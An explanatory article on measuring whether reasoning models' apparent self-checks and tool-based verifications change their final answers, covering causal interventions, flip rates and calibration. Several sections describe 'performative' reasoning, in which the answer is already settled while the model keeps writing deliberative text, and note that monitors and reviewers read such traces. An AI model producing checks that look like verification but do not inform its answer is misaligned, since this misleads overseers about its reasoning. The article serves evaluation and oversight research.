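# Testing whether a model's verification steps change its final answers

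## What an apparent verification step is, and why reading the trace does not settle its effect

A large language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, computing each token from all the text before it. A reasoning model is a language model that writes out working before it gives its answer. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes two well-known examples from the Chinese company DeepSeek, DeepSeek-R1-Zero and DeepSeek-R1. In training, R1-Zero was prompted to put its reasoning inside one pair of tags and its final answer inside another.

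A model's trace, or rollout, is everything it writes while solving one problem, along with its calls to outside tools and what those tools return. Partway through, the model usually states a possible answer, called a candidate answer. The earliest candidate is the first answer. The model often keeps writing after it, with a "wait" or a "let me double-check" and some reworking. A reflection is the text between one candidate answer and the next, or between the last candidate and the end of the reasoning.

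A check is any step that appears to verify an answer, whether by reflection or by a tool call. A check is confirmatory if the answer is the same before and after it, corrective if the answer goes from wrong to right, and harmful if it goes from right to wrong. A model can also replace one wrong answer with another, which does not affect accuracy. These names describe only the answers before and after the check, and do not imply that the check caused any change.

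### Running a program in mid-trace

Some models can run code while they reason, using a code interpreter that executes the programs they write, usually in Python, in a sandbox sealed off from other systems. *ReTool* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes how this works in a ByteDance training method for mathematics problems. The model writes ordinary text until it opens a code tag and writes a program. When it closes the tag, the surrounding software pauses the writing, runs the program in the sandbox, and inserts the output or error message into the trace between two further tags. The model then continues from the lengthened text and may call the interpreter again before it answers.

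The tool result, which is pasted into the trace, is the only part of the trace that the model did not write. Feng and colleagues exclude it from the training loss so that outside text does not disrupt learning. It is still part of the input from which the model computes each later token, along with the question and the earlier working, but nothing in the loop forces the final answer to agree with it.

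Not every tool call is a check. By the end of ReTool training, nearly 98% of responses contained code. Feng and colleagues had another language model sort the snippets by purpose, and calculation and verification were the most common. A program that works out the first answer is a calculation, while one that recomputes an answer already in the trace is a check. The model scored 67.0% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, against 40.0% for a version without code, but that gain includes the effects of both uses.

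### What the reward covers

Developers commonly train reasoning models by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem several times, each attempt receives a score, and training makes the better attempts more probable. In outcome-based reinforcement learning, the score depends only on whether the final answer is correct. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this training, explains that the method is appealing because for many tasks nobody can easily demonstrate the right path, but a program can compare an answer with the known result or run a code patch against its tests. Feng and colleagues give +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, with no separate reward for code that runs. Guo and colleagues add a reward for using the right tags but do not constrain the reasoning between them.

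Training can make checks more common even when the checks themselves don't raise the reward. Guo and colleagues use group relative policy optimisation, in which the model writes sixteen traces for a question and each trace gets an "advantage" equal to its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. *Exploring Extrinsic and Intrinsic Properties for Effective Reasoning with Code Interpreter* (Payoungkhamdee, Laosaengpha and colleagues, 2026) applies the same method to models that run code, with rewards of +1 for right traces and −1 for wrong ones. With those rewards, if four of the sixteen traces are right, the average reward is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.866, so each right trace has an advantage of 1.5 / 0.866 = 1.73 and each wrong trace has one of −0.5 / 0.866 = −0.58.

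That single number applies to every token in the trace, so a recheck that changes nothing in a correct trace gets the same upward push as the multiplication that produced the answer. If rechecks were equally common in correct and incorrect traces, the pushes would cancel, because the advantages in a group add up to zero. Rechecks become more frequent when they are more common in the correct traces. The reward is the same whether that happens because rechecks repair errors or because the model tends to write them when the working has come out cleanly, and so was mostly right already.

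Verification can become more frequent even if nobody rewards it. Guo and colleagues report that R1-Zero wrote more verification and reflection as training went on, with a sudden jump in its use of the word "wait", while its accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. This leaves open whether the increases in verification and accuracy were related.

### Three traces for one problem

Take a small invented problem. A school buys 17 boxes of 24 pencils and hands out 39 pencils. How many are left? The right answer is 369. In one trace the model makes a slip and then corrects it:

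> 17 × 24 is 398. Taking away 39 leaves 359, so the answer is 359. Wait, let me double-check that. 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, which makes 408. Taking away 39 leaves 369. The answer is 369.

In another it writes the same words of doubt and repeats itself:

> 17 × 24 is 408. Taking away 39 leaves 369, so the answer is 369. Wait, let me double-check that. 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, which makes 408. Taking away 39 leaves 369. The answer is 369.

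And here it calls the interpreter:

> 17 × 24 is 408. Taking away 39 leaves 369, so the answer is 369. Let me verify this with code.
>
> `print(17 * 24 - 39)`
>
> Interpreter output: `369`
>
> The code confirms it. The answer is 369.

The correcting trace and the repeating trace are identical from the word "Wait" onward, so the wording of a check is a poor guide even to whether the answer changed. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) allows for this in its labelling rules, which classify a step such as "I still get 70" as unsuccessful repair and do not let words like "verify" and "recompute" override the outcome.

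A reader can still compare the candidate answers and sort the pencil traces into one corrective check and two confirmatory ones, but this does not show how the checks affected the final answers. In the correcting trace, the same model, stopped at 359 and told to answer, might have redone the sum and given 369 anyway. In the repeating trace, the recheck appears to do nothing, but without it the model might have taken a different line of working and finished on a wrong number. Each trace records only one draw from many possible continuations.

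### Commitment before the check, and results that go unused

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives direct evidence that a model's answer can be fixed well before the text shows any sign of it. Its probes are small classifiers trained to predict the final answer from the model's internal activations partway through a trace. They were tested on DeepSeek-R1 and on GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI. On MMLU-Redux, a multiple-choice test that mostly needs recall, the probes could predict the final answer from early in the reasoning, long before a second language model could do so from the text alone. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, prediction from the activations and prediction from the text improved almost together for DeepSeek-R1, but a sizeable gap remained for GPT-OSS.

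In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) estimated how much probability a model's internal state already gave to the correct answer at each reasoning step, using nine models and seven benchmarks. In 58.0% of the mismatches they detected between this estimate and the text, the estimate had settled but the model kept writing deliberative prose. The committed answer never changed during such a step in any of the 314 instances that contained one. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a step is included in this category only if the estimate barely moves.

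A model may even decide to run a check before it states a reason for doing so. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could decode from a model's activations whether it would call a tool before the reasoning began, in some cases before its first token. When they altered those activations and the decision flipped, the reasoning often went on to justify the new choice. So when a model writes "let me verify this with code", it may have been going to make the call anyway. These results don't show what the model does with the tool's output.

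The text does provide some evidence. Boppana and colleagues also found that backtracking and sudden realisations occur almost exclusively in responses where the probes detect a large shift in the predicted answer, so expressions of doubt do follow real uncertainty to some degree. But this holds for whole responses. Judging a single check would require matching a particular change of course in the text to a particular shift inside the model, and their results on that were inconsistent.

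The other difficulty is that a check can return good information that the model does not use. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026), which studies agents that type commands into a computer, allows for this in its labelling rules. A check counts as exposing an error if its output visibly contradicts the task, even when the agent at first fails to notice. *When to Trust Tools?* (2026), which studies models that solve mathematics problems with code, has a category named "Tool Ignored", and its grading prompt has a judge assess whether the program's result was correct separately from the model's final answer.

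In the pencil example, a model that compared the output with its own number would naturally write "The code confirms it", but so would a model that writes that sentence after nearly any output. Both behave the same way when the interpreter prints 369, so the difference would show only if someone changed the output, for example to 396.

### Observing a check and intervening on it

Observing checks means taking traces as they come and noting which contain checks and how they ended. Comparing accuracy between traces with many checks and traces with few can easily mislead. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) found in *First Try Matters* that reasoning models reflect more on easy mathematics problems than on hard ones. If all the problems are pooled, traces with many checks will therefore look more accurate even if the checks had no effect.

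Intervening means deliberately changing the trace or a tool result, holding everything before that point fixed, and observing what follows. Payoungkhamdee and colleagues observed that the stronger code-using models show more verification and backtracking. They also intervened by adding words such as "wait" at the point where a model would have stopped reasoning, which raised accuracy on mathematical, ordering and optimisation tasks but had limited benefit elsewhere. Only the intervention tests what extra checking does, and its benefit was less consistent across tasks than the correlation would suggest.

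In *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) randomly changed numbers in the working before a self-check, left the correct self-check alone, and asked the model for its answer. In one case the model ignored the check and answered wrongly, and in another it followed the check and answered correctly. The same change to the repeating pencil trace would turn the first 408 into 418 and the first 369 into 379, and leave the recheck as it was. The model would then answer 369 if it used the recheck and 379 if it relied on the earlier line.

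Zhao and colleagues write the effect of a step as a difference between two probabilities, Pr(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) − Pr(Y = 1 | do(X = 0)). Here Y = 1 means that the model gives the same answer it gave with its full reasoning, X = 1 leaves the step as the model wrote it, and X = 0 replaces it with an altered version. The "do" means that the experimenter sets X, regardless of what the model would have written, instead of only observing it. The question to ask about any apparent verification step is what the final answer would have been without it.

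### Who needs the reply

Claims that training taught a model to verify most clearly need a test of whether the checks change final answers, because many of these claims rest on counts. *SRPO* (2025) counts responses that contain phrases of rechecking and correction, finds that they become more frequent during training, and concludes that the model develops "self-verification" ability. *R1-Code-Interpreter* (2025) describes emergent self-checking and plots the share of answers that include a check by code. Feng and colleagues illustrate emergent self-correction with a program that crashed because a function was undefined, which the model then rewrote so that it ran. The model did fix the crash, but one example cannot show how often such repairs correct a final answer.

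The counts have another weakness. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) tested DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model from which R1-Zero was trained, on 500 mathematics questions and found that its responses already included "wait" and "verify the problem". The paper also found that more frequent self-reflection after training did not necessarily go with higher accuracy.

There is also evidence that a model's answers can come to depend less on its reasoning while its scores improve. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 40 tasks with outcome rewards and measured how much its answer depended on its reasoning by cutting the reasoning off at every token. On 18 tasks, the dependence ended close to zero. It rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy gained more than 50 points. Given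 that rise and the model's small size, the result doesn't show that reasoning is unimportant in general.

People who pay for tokens also pay for the model's checks. Kang and colleagues found that most reflections merely confirm the first answer. The text after that answer made up 16.8% to 47.8% of all tokens, depending on the model, and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. Boppana and colleagues stopped models once a probe was confident of the answer, which saved up to 80% of tokens on MMLU-Redux and 30% on GPQA-Diamond with similar accuracy. Whether cutting a check only saves tokens or also harms the answer depends on what the check would have done.

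Some people trust an answer because the model checked it. Li and colleagues note that human reviewers and monitoring models increasingly read traces to judge whether a system reasoned competently and safely. But a recheck that reaffirms a wrong answer is as reassuring to read as one that reaffirms a right answer. A reader who accepts 369 because a program printed it is assuming that the model would have changed its answer if the program had printed something else.

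## Deciding which effect to measure

A tester can ask whether a check matters in several ways. They could ask whether the model would have answered differently if the program had printed another number, whether the answer after the check differs from the one before it, whether accuracy would fall if the model could not check, or whether the answer depends on this one check when the rest of the trace stays the same. Each question needs its own comparison, and the results can conflict.

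### Answers before and after

The simplest comparison needs only the finished trace. Write A_before for the last candidate answer before a check and A_after for the first one after it. Then

flip rate = (checks where A_after ≠ A_before) / (all checks)

This rate is usually low. In *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) ran three open reasoning models on five sets of mathematics, science and general-knowledge questions. Between 84% and 89% of the traces contained only one distinct answer, which the models stated about five to nine times on average. *Self-Verification Dilemma* found that roughly 85–95% of rechecks changed neither an intermediate result nor the final answer.

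Like any reading of finished traces, a flip rate can't show what would have happened without the checks.

### Accuracy with and without the check

Suppose a model attempts 100 easy and 100 hard problems. It gets 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones right, and checking makes no difference to either figure. It checks its work on 80 of the easy problems but only 20 of the hard ones, in line with the finding of Kang and colleagues that models reflect more on easy problems. The checked traces contain 72 + 6 = 78 right answers out of 100, and the unchecked ones contain 18 + 24 = 42. So

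P(correct | check) − P(correct | no check) = 0.78 − 0.42 = 0.36

This looks like a large benefit, but it comes entirely from the difficulty of the problems. If the experimenter makes the model check on all 200 problems, it gets 120 right, and if the experimenter prevents checking on all 200, it again gets 120 right:

P(correct | do(check)) − P(correct | do(no check)) = 0.60 − 0.60 = 0

The "do" again marks a value that the experimenter sets. *Causality, mediation and time* illustrates this with a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. Setting a variable removes the arrows that point into it and leaves the rest of the diagram unchanged. Here that removes the arrow from difficulty to checking, so difficulty can no longer produce a false association between checks and right answers.

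The average treatment effect is this difference averaged over all the problems:

ATE = E[Y | do(X = 1)] − E[Y | do(X = 0)]

E stands for the average, X = 1 means that the model may check, and X = 0 means that it may not. If Y is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average treatment effect is the net gain in accuracy from letting the model check. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) estimated this effect in *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* for six models that can crop and enlarge parts of an image while they reason. They ran each model with the tool and again with a prompt that did not offer it, keeping the weights and the sampling method the same. Across five benchmarks, the difference in accuracy ranged from −3.7 to +21.3 percentage points.

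A model that is allowed to use a tool may not use it, so *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) runs each problem in three ways: without the tool, with a mandatory call, and with the model free to decide. The first two runs show whether the tool helps on that problem, and the third shows whether the model calls it when it helps. Comparing only the first and third runs would mix the tool's value with the model's judgement about when to use it.

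### The result and the act of calling

The causal graph of a tool call has four nodes: the question, the tool call, the result and the answer. The question affects the call, because the model uses it to decide whether to call the tool and what to send. The call determines the result, and the result can affect the answer. The question also affects the answer directly, since the model could answer without any tool. Finally, the call can affect the answer other than through the result.

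Wang and colleagues call that last path an action-induced shortcut. For instance, zooming in might make a model more confident in its earlier guess, whatever the enlarged picture shows.

To separate the two paths, the experimenter keeps the call and replaces only the result. With T for the call and O for the result:

effect through the result = E[Y | do(T = call, O = real result)] − E[Y | do(T = call, O = substitute)]

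effect of the shortcut = E[Y | do(T = call, O = substitute)] − E[Y | do(T = no call)]

If a model scores 60% without the verification call, 66% with the call and a useless result, and 70% with the real result, the total effect is 10 percentage points. Making the call contributes 6 points and the result contributes 4.

The effect through the result is an indirect effect, because the call affects the answer by way of the result. The two parts add up to the total here only because the shortcut is measured starting from no call, and the result's contribution is measured starting from a call already made. Two effects measured from the same starting point need not add up to the total. Judea Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013) gives the general rule, in which the total effect equals the indirect effect minus the direct effect of the reverse change.

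The size of the indirect effect also depends heavily on the substitute for the real result. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) kept the prompt, the available actions and the sampling method fixed and changed only what the tool returned. In a small trial with school mathematics problems and a calculator, the open model Qwen2.5-7B scored 83% with true results, 52% with results withheld and 14% with misleading ones. True results raised the score by 31 points compared with no results, but by 69 points compared with misleading ones. The larger figure combines the loss of the calculator's help with the harm done by the false numbers.

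### One step among the others

Zhao and colleagues apply the same kind of difference to a single step, leaving all the earlier steps intact:

effect of the step = Pr(y* | earlier steps intact, do(step intact)) − Pr(y* | earlier steps intact, do(step altered))

Here y* is the model's answer after its full reasoning, and the probability the model assigns to it can change slightly even when the answer stays the same. They call the difference in this probability the step's necessity, and pair it with a sufficiency score computed with the earlier steps altered too. Since y* may be wrong, a large effect shows that the step influenced the answer but doesn't show that the answer improved.

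A step can also score near zero because another step has the same effect. Suppose a model first gets 359 for the pencil problem, then redoes the sum in words and runs a program, and both give 369. If either check alone is enough to correct the answer, deleting one still leaves 369, so neither looks necessary. Deleting both might bring back 359. A run with all checking switched off would detect this combined effect, which testing checks one at a time would miss.

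### How the effects come apart

Suppose a model's first answer is right on 700 of 1,000 problems. If a check confirms the answer in 950 cases and corrects it in the other 50, accuracy rises from 70% to 75% and a sixth of the errors disappear, so a check can be useful even if it confirms 95% of answers. *Self-Verification Dilemma* treats its similar confirmation rates as a sign that models check too much. That may be right in terms of compute, but the rates alone don't show it, because it depends on how the remaining 5–15% of rechecks affect accuracy and how many tokens the confirmations use.

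Now suppose the check changes 200 of the 1,000 answers, 100 from wrong to right and 100 from right to wrong. It changes one answer in five, but accuracy stays at 70%.

Wang and colleagues found disagreements of this sort in real models. On MME-RealWorld-Lite, a test of detailed image perception, a model called Thyme scored 55.2% with its image tool and 48.9% without it. When they replaced every returned image with a random crop from the same picture, it scored 56.2%. So having the tool helped, but the images it returned apparently did not. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 51.0% with the tool, 54.7% without it and 29.7% with random crops. Its answers depended heavily on the returned images, yet it did slightly better with no tool. Part of the drop with random crops probably comes from runs that used up their allowance of calls before answering.

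### What a confirming check is worth

Someone could accept all this and still argue that a check is useful even when it doesn't change the answer, because it justifies more confidence in that answer. For example, a person who does a sum twice and gets the same number has good reason to trust it more.

How much a reader of the trace learns from a confirmation depends on how often the check also confirms wrong answers. Suppose first answers are right 70% of the time, and the check confirms 98% of the right ones and 95% of the wrong ones. The probability that a confirmed answer is right is then 0.686 / (0.686 + 0.285), or 71%, so the reader learns almost nothing from the confirmation. If the check confirmed only 20% of the wrong answers, the probability would be 0.686 / (0.686 + 0.060), or 92%.

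The model's own confidence needs a similar test. It is well calibrated if, for example, answers given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses three measures. Expected calibration error groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

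A verification step can make a model's confidence more accurate without changing any answers, and a count of changed answers would miss this effect. Suppose 80% of answers are right. If the step raises every confidence from 0.7 to 0.9, the Brier score stays at 0.17, so the model's confidence is higher but no more accurate. If the step instead raises confidence to 0.9 on right answers and lowers it to 0.5 on wrong ones, the score falls to 0.058 (lower is better). *CALIBER* (2026) reports this second pattern in a 7-billion-parameter model trained to produce it. On one set of mathematics problems, average confidence rose from 0.785 to 0.835 on questions the model got right and fell from 0.626 to 0.545 on those it got wrong.

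Yoon and colleagues' results come closest to supporting the objection. They used another model to cut exploration and backtracking out of a reasoning model's traces, then had the reasoning model answer again from the edited traces. On TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, accuracy barely changed, from 72.7% to 73.1%, but calibration error rose from 0.042 to 0.161. Comparing accuracy alone would have missed this effect. However, the edit kept only the parts that supported the final answer, and reading this one-sided case may have made the model overconfident. The result is therefore better evidence that considering alternatives affects calibration than that repeating a calculation does. Adding "Wait" to force more reasoning did not reliably improve calibration.

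Other results are mixed, and some go the other way:

- Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, looked at questions that a small model got wrong both with and without tools. After training with web search, its average confidence in those wrong answers rose from 0.879 to 0.948 on one set of factual questions. After training with a code interpreter, it fell from 0.971 to 0.890 on a set of mathematics problems. That is an improvement, but the model was still 89% confident in wrong answers.
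- Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, found that Gemini 2.5 Flash became more overconfident as they gave it more room to reason. Its task was to guess how much confidence experts had placed in climate and health claims, which is some distance from checking its own sums.
- Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, asked small models whether the answer they had just chosen was correct. On school science questions this raised the AUROC of Qwen2.5-7B to 0.886, from 0.555 for a baseline that used only the probabilities of the answer options. On questions about common misconceptions, it lowered that of a small DeepSeek model from 0.614 to 0.494.

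None of these experiments isolates a confirming check. To do that, a tester would start many runs from the same first answer, let half of them check and make the other half stop, and ask for confidence in the same way in both. Confidence is already somewhat better calibrated after a model answers than before, according to *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026). Without a common first answer, the tester would attribute that improvement to the check. One way to ask for confidence, used by Cheng and colleagues, is to add an unfinished sentence about confidence on a scale from 0 to 9 after each candidate answer and read off the probabilities of the digits. If the checked runs had better Brier scores and AUROC, confirmation would be worthwhile even if no answers changed.

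### Matching the question to the intervention

How much access a tester needs depends on the effect being measured. Wang and colleagues point out that switching a tool off or corrupting its results works even on a closed model, provided the tester can run the model and control what the tool returns. Their measure for a single call, Visual Evidence Gain, also needs token probabilities.

| Question | Intervention | Access needed |
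|---|---|---|
| Does the answer after the check differ from the one before? | None: compare candidate answers in finished traces | Text only, including the reasoning |
| Does accuracy fall if the model cannot check? | Run the same problems with checking on and off | Text only: final answers from both runs |
| Does the content of the result matter, or only the call? | Keep the call and replace its result | Control of tool results |
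| Does the answer depend on this one step, given the others? | Alter the step and leave the earlier steps intact | Token probabilities and the ability to edit the trace |
| Are confirmed answers better calibrated? | Continue from the same first answer with and without the check, and ask for confidence | Text only for stated confidence, plus the ability to stop the trace; token probabilities for a finer reading |

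## Finding the first answer and counting how often later checks change it

Testers usually start by comparing the answers before and after a check, which is the simplest measurement. The answers are hard to find because a trace can run to hundreds of lines full of numbers, and only a few of those lines answer the question. Kang and colleagues developed a procedure for picking out those lines and applied it to eight reasoning models.

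### The procedure

1. Split the model's reasoning into lines and number them.
2. Give a second language model, the extractor, the problem and the numbered lines. Have it list every line that presents a candidate answer, along with the answer.
3. Compare each candidate with the known correct answer, using a program with fixed rules.
4. Sort each pair of consecutive candidates by what happened to the answer between them.

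The extractor's prompt tells it to work out exactly what the problem asks for, then to mark any line that states this quantity or is one mechanical step away from it. If the problem asks for the remainder when N is divided by 1,000 and a line gives N = 123456, the extractor records 456. It skips lines that give only an intermediate result. When a line repeats an earlier answer, the extractor records the answer again. It doesn't judge whether an answer is correct.

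The last step has five possible outcomes. In the pencil problem, where the right answer is 369, they look like this:

| Change | Example | Kind of check |
|---|---|---|
| Right to right | 369, then 369 | Confirmatory |
| Wrong to the same wrong answer | 359, then 359 | Confirmatory |
| Wrong to another wrong answer | 359, then 379 | Neither |
| Wrong to right | 359, then 369 | Corrective |
| Right to wrong | 369, then 359 | Harmful |

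A trace with n candidates has n − 1 such pairs.

*Know When to Stop* (2026) finds candidates by searching for set wordings such as "the answer is X", which takes less compute than using a language model but misses answers phrased differently. Cheng and colleagues use a language model, as Kang and colleagues do, but apply a stricter rule that counts a line only if the model being tested could plausibly stop there. This rule excludes "maybe the answer is 5" and bare equations such as "180 + 24 = 204", while Kang and colleagues would accept the equation if 204 is what the problem asks for. The two methods' candidate counts are therefore not directly comparable.

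### Eight models on five sets of problems

Kang and colleagues used five mathematics benchmarks. Each model made 32 attempts at each of the 30 problems in AIME 2024 and the 30 in AIME 2025. It made four attempts at each of the 83 problems from the AMC, an easier American competition, and one at each of the 675 problems in Olympiad Bench and the 500 in Math500, for a total of 3,427 traces.

For every model, more than 90% of reflections were confirmatory. Corrective reflections usually made up less than 2%. The table below gives each model's accuracy and token use, averaged over the five benchmarks, and its number of candidate answers per trace on a hard benchmark and an easy one.

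| Model | First answer right (%) | Final answer right (%) | Gain (points) | Tokens up to first answer | Tokens after it | Candidates, AIME 2024 | Candidates, Math500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-7B-RL | 78.8 | 81.2 | 2.4 | 8,692 | 2,240 | 3.64 | 5.79 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 61.5 | 64.4 | 2.9 | 5,061 | 894 | 3.50 | 2.47 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 62.3 | 65.1 | 2.8 | 6,149 | 1,259 | 3.84 | 4.52 |
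| Qwen3-8B | 81.2 | 84.7 | 3.5 | 7,918 | 3,305 | 4.27 | 6.94 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 79.8 | 81.4 | 1.6 | 7,900 | 2,633 | 3.55 | 6.32 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 79.3 | 82.4 | 3.1 | 3,763 | 1,005 | 3.22 | 3.01 |
| Magistral-Small-2506 | 82.0 | 85.0 | 3.0 | 9,465 | 6,477 | 3.85 | 9.32 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 89.1 | 90.6 | 1.5 | 7,189 | 3,114 | 3.65 | 6.34 |

The text after the first answer takes up about 15% to 41% of the tokens by these averages from the paper's appendix, somewhat less than the 16.8% to 47.8% in its main text. Writing more tokens did not bring a larger gain. Magistral wrote 6,477 tokens per trace after its first answer and gained 3.0 points, while gpt-oss-20b wrote 1,005 and gained 3.1.

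The gain varies widely between benchmarks. Averaged over the eight models, it is 0.6 points on AIME 2024, 0.6 on the AMC, 2.1 on AIME 2025, 3.8 on Math500 and 6.0 on Olympiad Bench. On AIME 2024, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's accuracy fell from 53.3% to 52.1%. Part of this pattern may come from the scoring. AIME answers are whole numbers, which are easy to extract and compare, but many Olympiad Bench answers are expressions or sets of solutions. If the extractor records only one of two solutions, or an expression in a form the program can't match, the first answer counts as wrong and the final answer looks like a correction.

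The finding that models reflect more on easy problems holds for the average and for six of the eight models, most strongly for Magistral, but DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and gpt-oss-20b gave slightly fewer candidate answers on Math500 than on AIME 2024. Cheng and colleagues' results are also mixed. Two of their three models proposed answers more often on AIME 2026 than on GSM8K, a set of school word problems (10.4 against 9.9 times per trace for Olmo 3 32B, and 8.9 against 7.7 for Qwen3 32B). The third, a distilled DeepSeek model, proposed answers less often on AIME 2026 (5.3 against 7.0).

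### How 2% and 3.5 points can both be true

A gain of 3.5 points is possible even if fewer than 2% of reflections correct an answer, because the gain is measured over traces, and a trace usually contains several reflections.

Score each candidate 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. From the first candidate to the last, the score changes by +1 at every wrong-to-right pair, by −1 at every right-to-wrong pair, and by nothing at the others. If the final answer is the same as the last candidate, averaging over all traces gives

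gain in accuracy = (pairs per trace) × (corrective share of pairs − harmful share of pairs)

Qwen3-8B averaged about 5.0 candidates over its 3,427 traces, which gives about 4.0 pairs of consecutive candidates per trace and 13,700 pairs in total. With each benchmark weighted by its number of traces, the model had about 113 more right answers at the end than at the first candidate, a gain of 3.3 points. (The 3.5 in the table weights the five benchmarks equally.) Corrections therefore exceeded harms by 113 / 13,700, or about 0.82% of pairs, which adds up to 3.3 points over 4.0 pairs per trace. A corrective share of 1.2% and a harmful share of 0.4% would be enough to produce this gain.

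The net gain of 113 traces looks larger with a third denominator, the number of first answers that were wrong. Qwen3-8B got about 735 first answers wrong, so the gain equals 15% of its initial errors. On Math500, its error rate fell from 7.8% to 2.6%, a reduction of two thirds.

The choice of denominator can affect whether checking seems to help or harm. *REIN* (2026) describes a method that trains a model to reflect on a draft answer before delivering it or declining to answer. Reflection repaired 82 of 747 wrong drafts (11.0%) and spoiled 22 of 2,454 right ones (0.9%). The repair rate is twelve times the spoiling rate, but there were fewer than four times as many repairs as spoiled answers, and the net gain was 60 of 3,201 answers, or 1.9 points. A stronger model with the same two rates and 950 of 1,000 drafts right would repair about 5 of its 50 wrong drafts and spoil about 9 of its right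 ones, so reflection would lower its accuracy.

### Counts on other models and outside mathematics

Cheng and colleagues provide the best check on whether the pattern extends beyond mathematics. On the graduate science questions in GPQA-Diamond, 79% of Olmo's traces contained only one distinct answer, compared with 91% for Qwen3 32B and 88% for the distilled DeepSeek model. On MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, the shares were 81%, 87% and 88%. So models mostly keep their answers outside mathematics too, though Olmo changed its answer about twice as often on these tests as on GSM8K. Words of doubt such as "Wait" or "But" were a poor guide to these changes, since in all three models they came directly after more than half of the answers that were not the last in their trace.

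This count doesn't separate changes that correct a wrong answer from changes that make a right answer wrong. It also leaves out traces that had not reached an answer after 32,768 tokens, in which the model may have changed course more often.

Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *FoE*, counted harmful changes and corrections separately by comparing the first full solution in a trace with the later ones. They tested five models on AIME 2025 and GPQA-Diamond, and changes from right to wrong outnumbered changes from wrong to right for every model on both benchmarks. For Qwen3-8B on AIME 2025, 15.5% of cases went from right to wrong and 5.4% went from wrong to right. Kang and colleagues found the opposite for the same model and benchmark, with accuracy rising from 67.9% to 70.8%. They marked every line that gave an answer, while Jiang, Dong and colleagues marked whole solutions, which may explain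 part of the disagreement. Whether later checks help or hurt on hard problems is uncertain until someone runs both procedures on the same traces.

The percentages that Jiang and colleagues report also need care, because they leave out the right-to-right cases. Qwen3-8B went from wrong to wrong in 79.1% of the cases counted and from wrong to right in 5.4%, so the chance that a wrong first solution stayed wrong is 79.1 / (79.1 + 5.4), or 94%. The paper gives this chance as 79.1%, but it calculates that from all the cases counted, including solutions that started out right.

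Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, examined what models did after their first answers to mathematics problems. DeepSeek-R1 corrected five wrong answers, all by changing the format. Alibaba's reasoning model QwQ corrected none and changed three correct answers to wrong ones. This supports the suspicion that some apparent corrections in other counts are differences in how the model wrote the answer.

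All the named models in these counts date from 2025 or earlier. No one appears to have published a five-way count for a model released in 2026, or for programming or other long tasks with tools. Chen and colleagues examined a newer model, MiniMax-M2, and found that self-monitoring steps were more common in its correct traces, unlike in the earlier models. That is a correlation across whole traces, but it is a reason not to assume that the old figures apply to newer models.

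### Steps that only affirm

Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models*, studied self-affirmation reflections, which are steps that look back at earlier work and only affirm it, usually when that work was already correct. To find these steps, they had a small distilled DeepSeek model solve 500 mathematics problems and split its solutions at the blank lines. They then asked a larger model first whether each step was a reflection and then whether it affirmed what came before. The larger model was right 80.6% of the time on solutions the researchers had labelled by hand. Most of its mistakes were on steps that repeated a conclusion without a phrase like "that's correct".

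They then looked at the most probable next words at the points where these steps began. Nearly all the likely continuations led to more checking before other reflections, but before self-affirmation reflections the model was often about as likely to continue the solution as to check it. The first word of a self-affirmation also tended to have a lower probability.

This suggested that such steps could be removed simply by setting the probability of "wait" to zero whenever the model gives it a low probability. Across five models, this shortened the output by 8.4% to 18.7% with almost no change in accuracy. Because the rule targets a single word, it also removes some reflections that were not self-affirmations, and the model can still start a check with another word. The result supports the view that many confirming steps are unnecessary but doesn't identify which ones.

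### Where the count goes wrong

An extractor may mistake an intermediate number for an answer. If it marks 408, the number of pencils before the school hands any out, as a candidate, then the change from 408 to 369 counts as a correction even though the model has only finished the calculation. Letting the extractor do the last step causes a different problem. If a trace gives N = 2016, the extractor may record the remainder 16, but the model might later omit that step and answer 2016. The count would then include a change from a right answer to a wrong one, even though the model never gave the right answer.

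Such errors matter because corrections are so rare. Kang and colleagues had four people judge 426 candidates extracted from 100 traces, and the raters accepted 94%, which leaves about 25 bad candidates. The same traces contain 326 pairs, so a corrective share of 2% would be about seven corrections. If even a few of the bad candidates were wrong numbers directly before a right answer, they could account for much of the corrective share.

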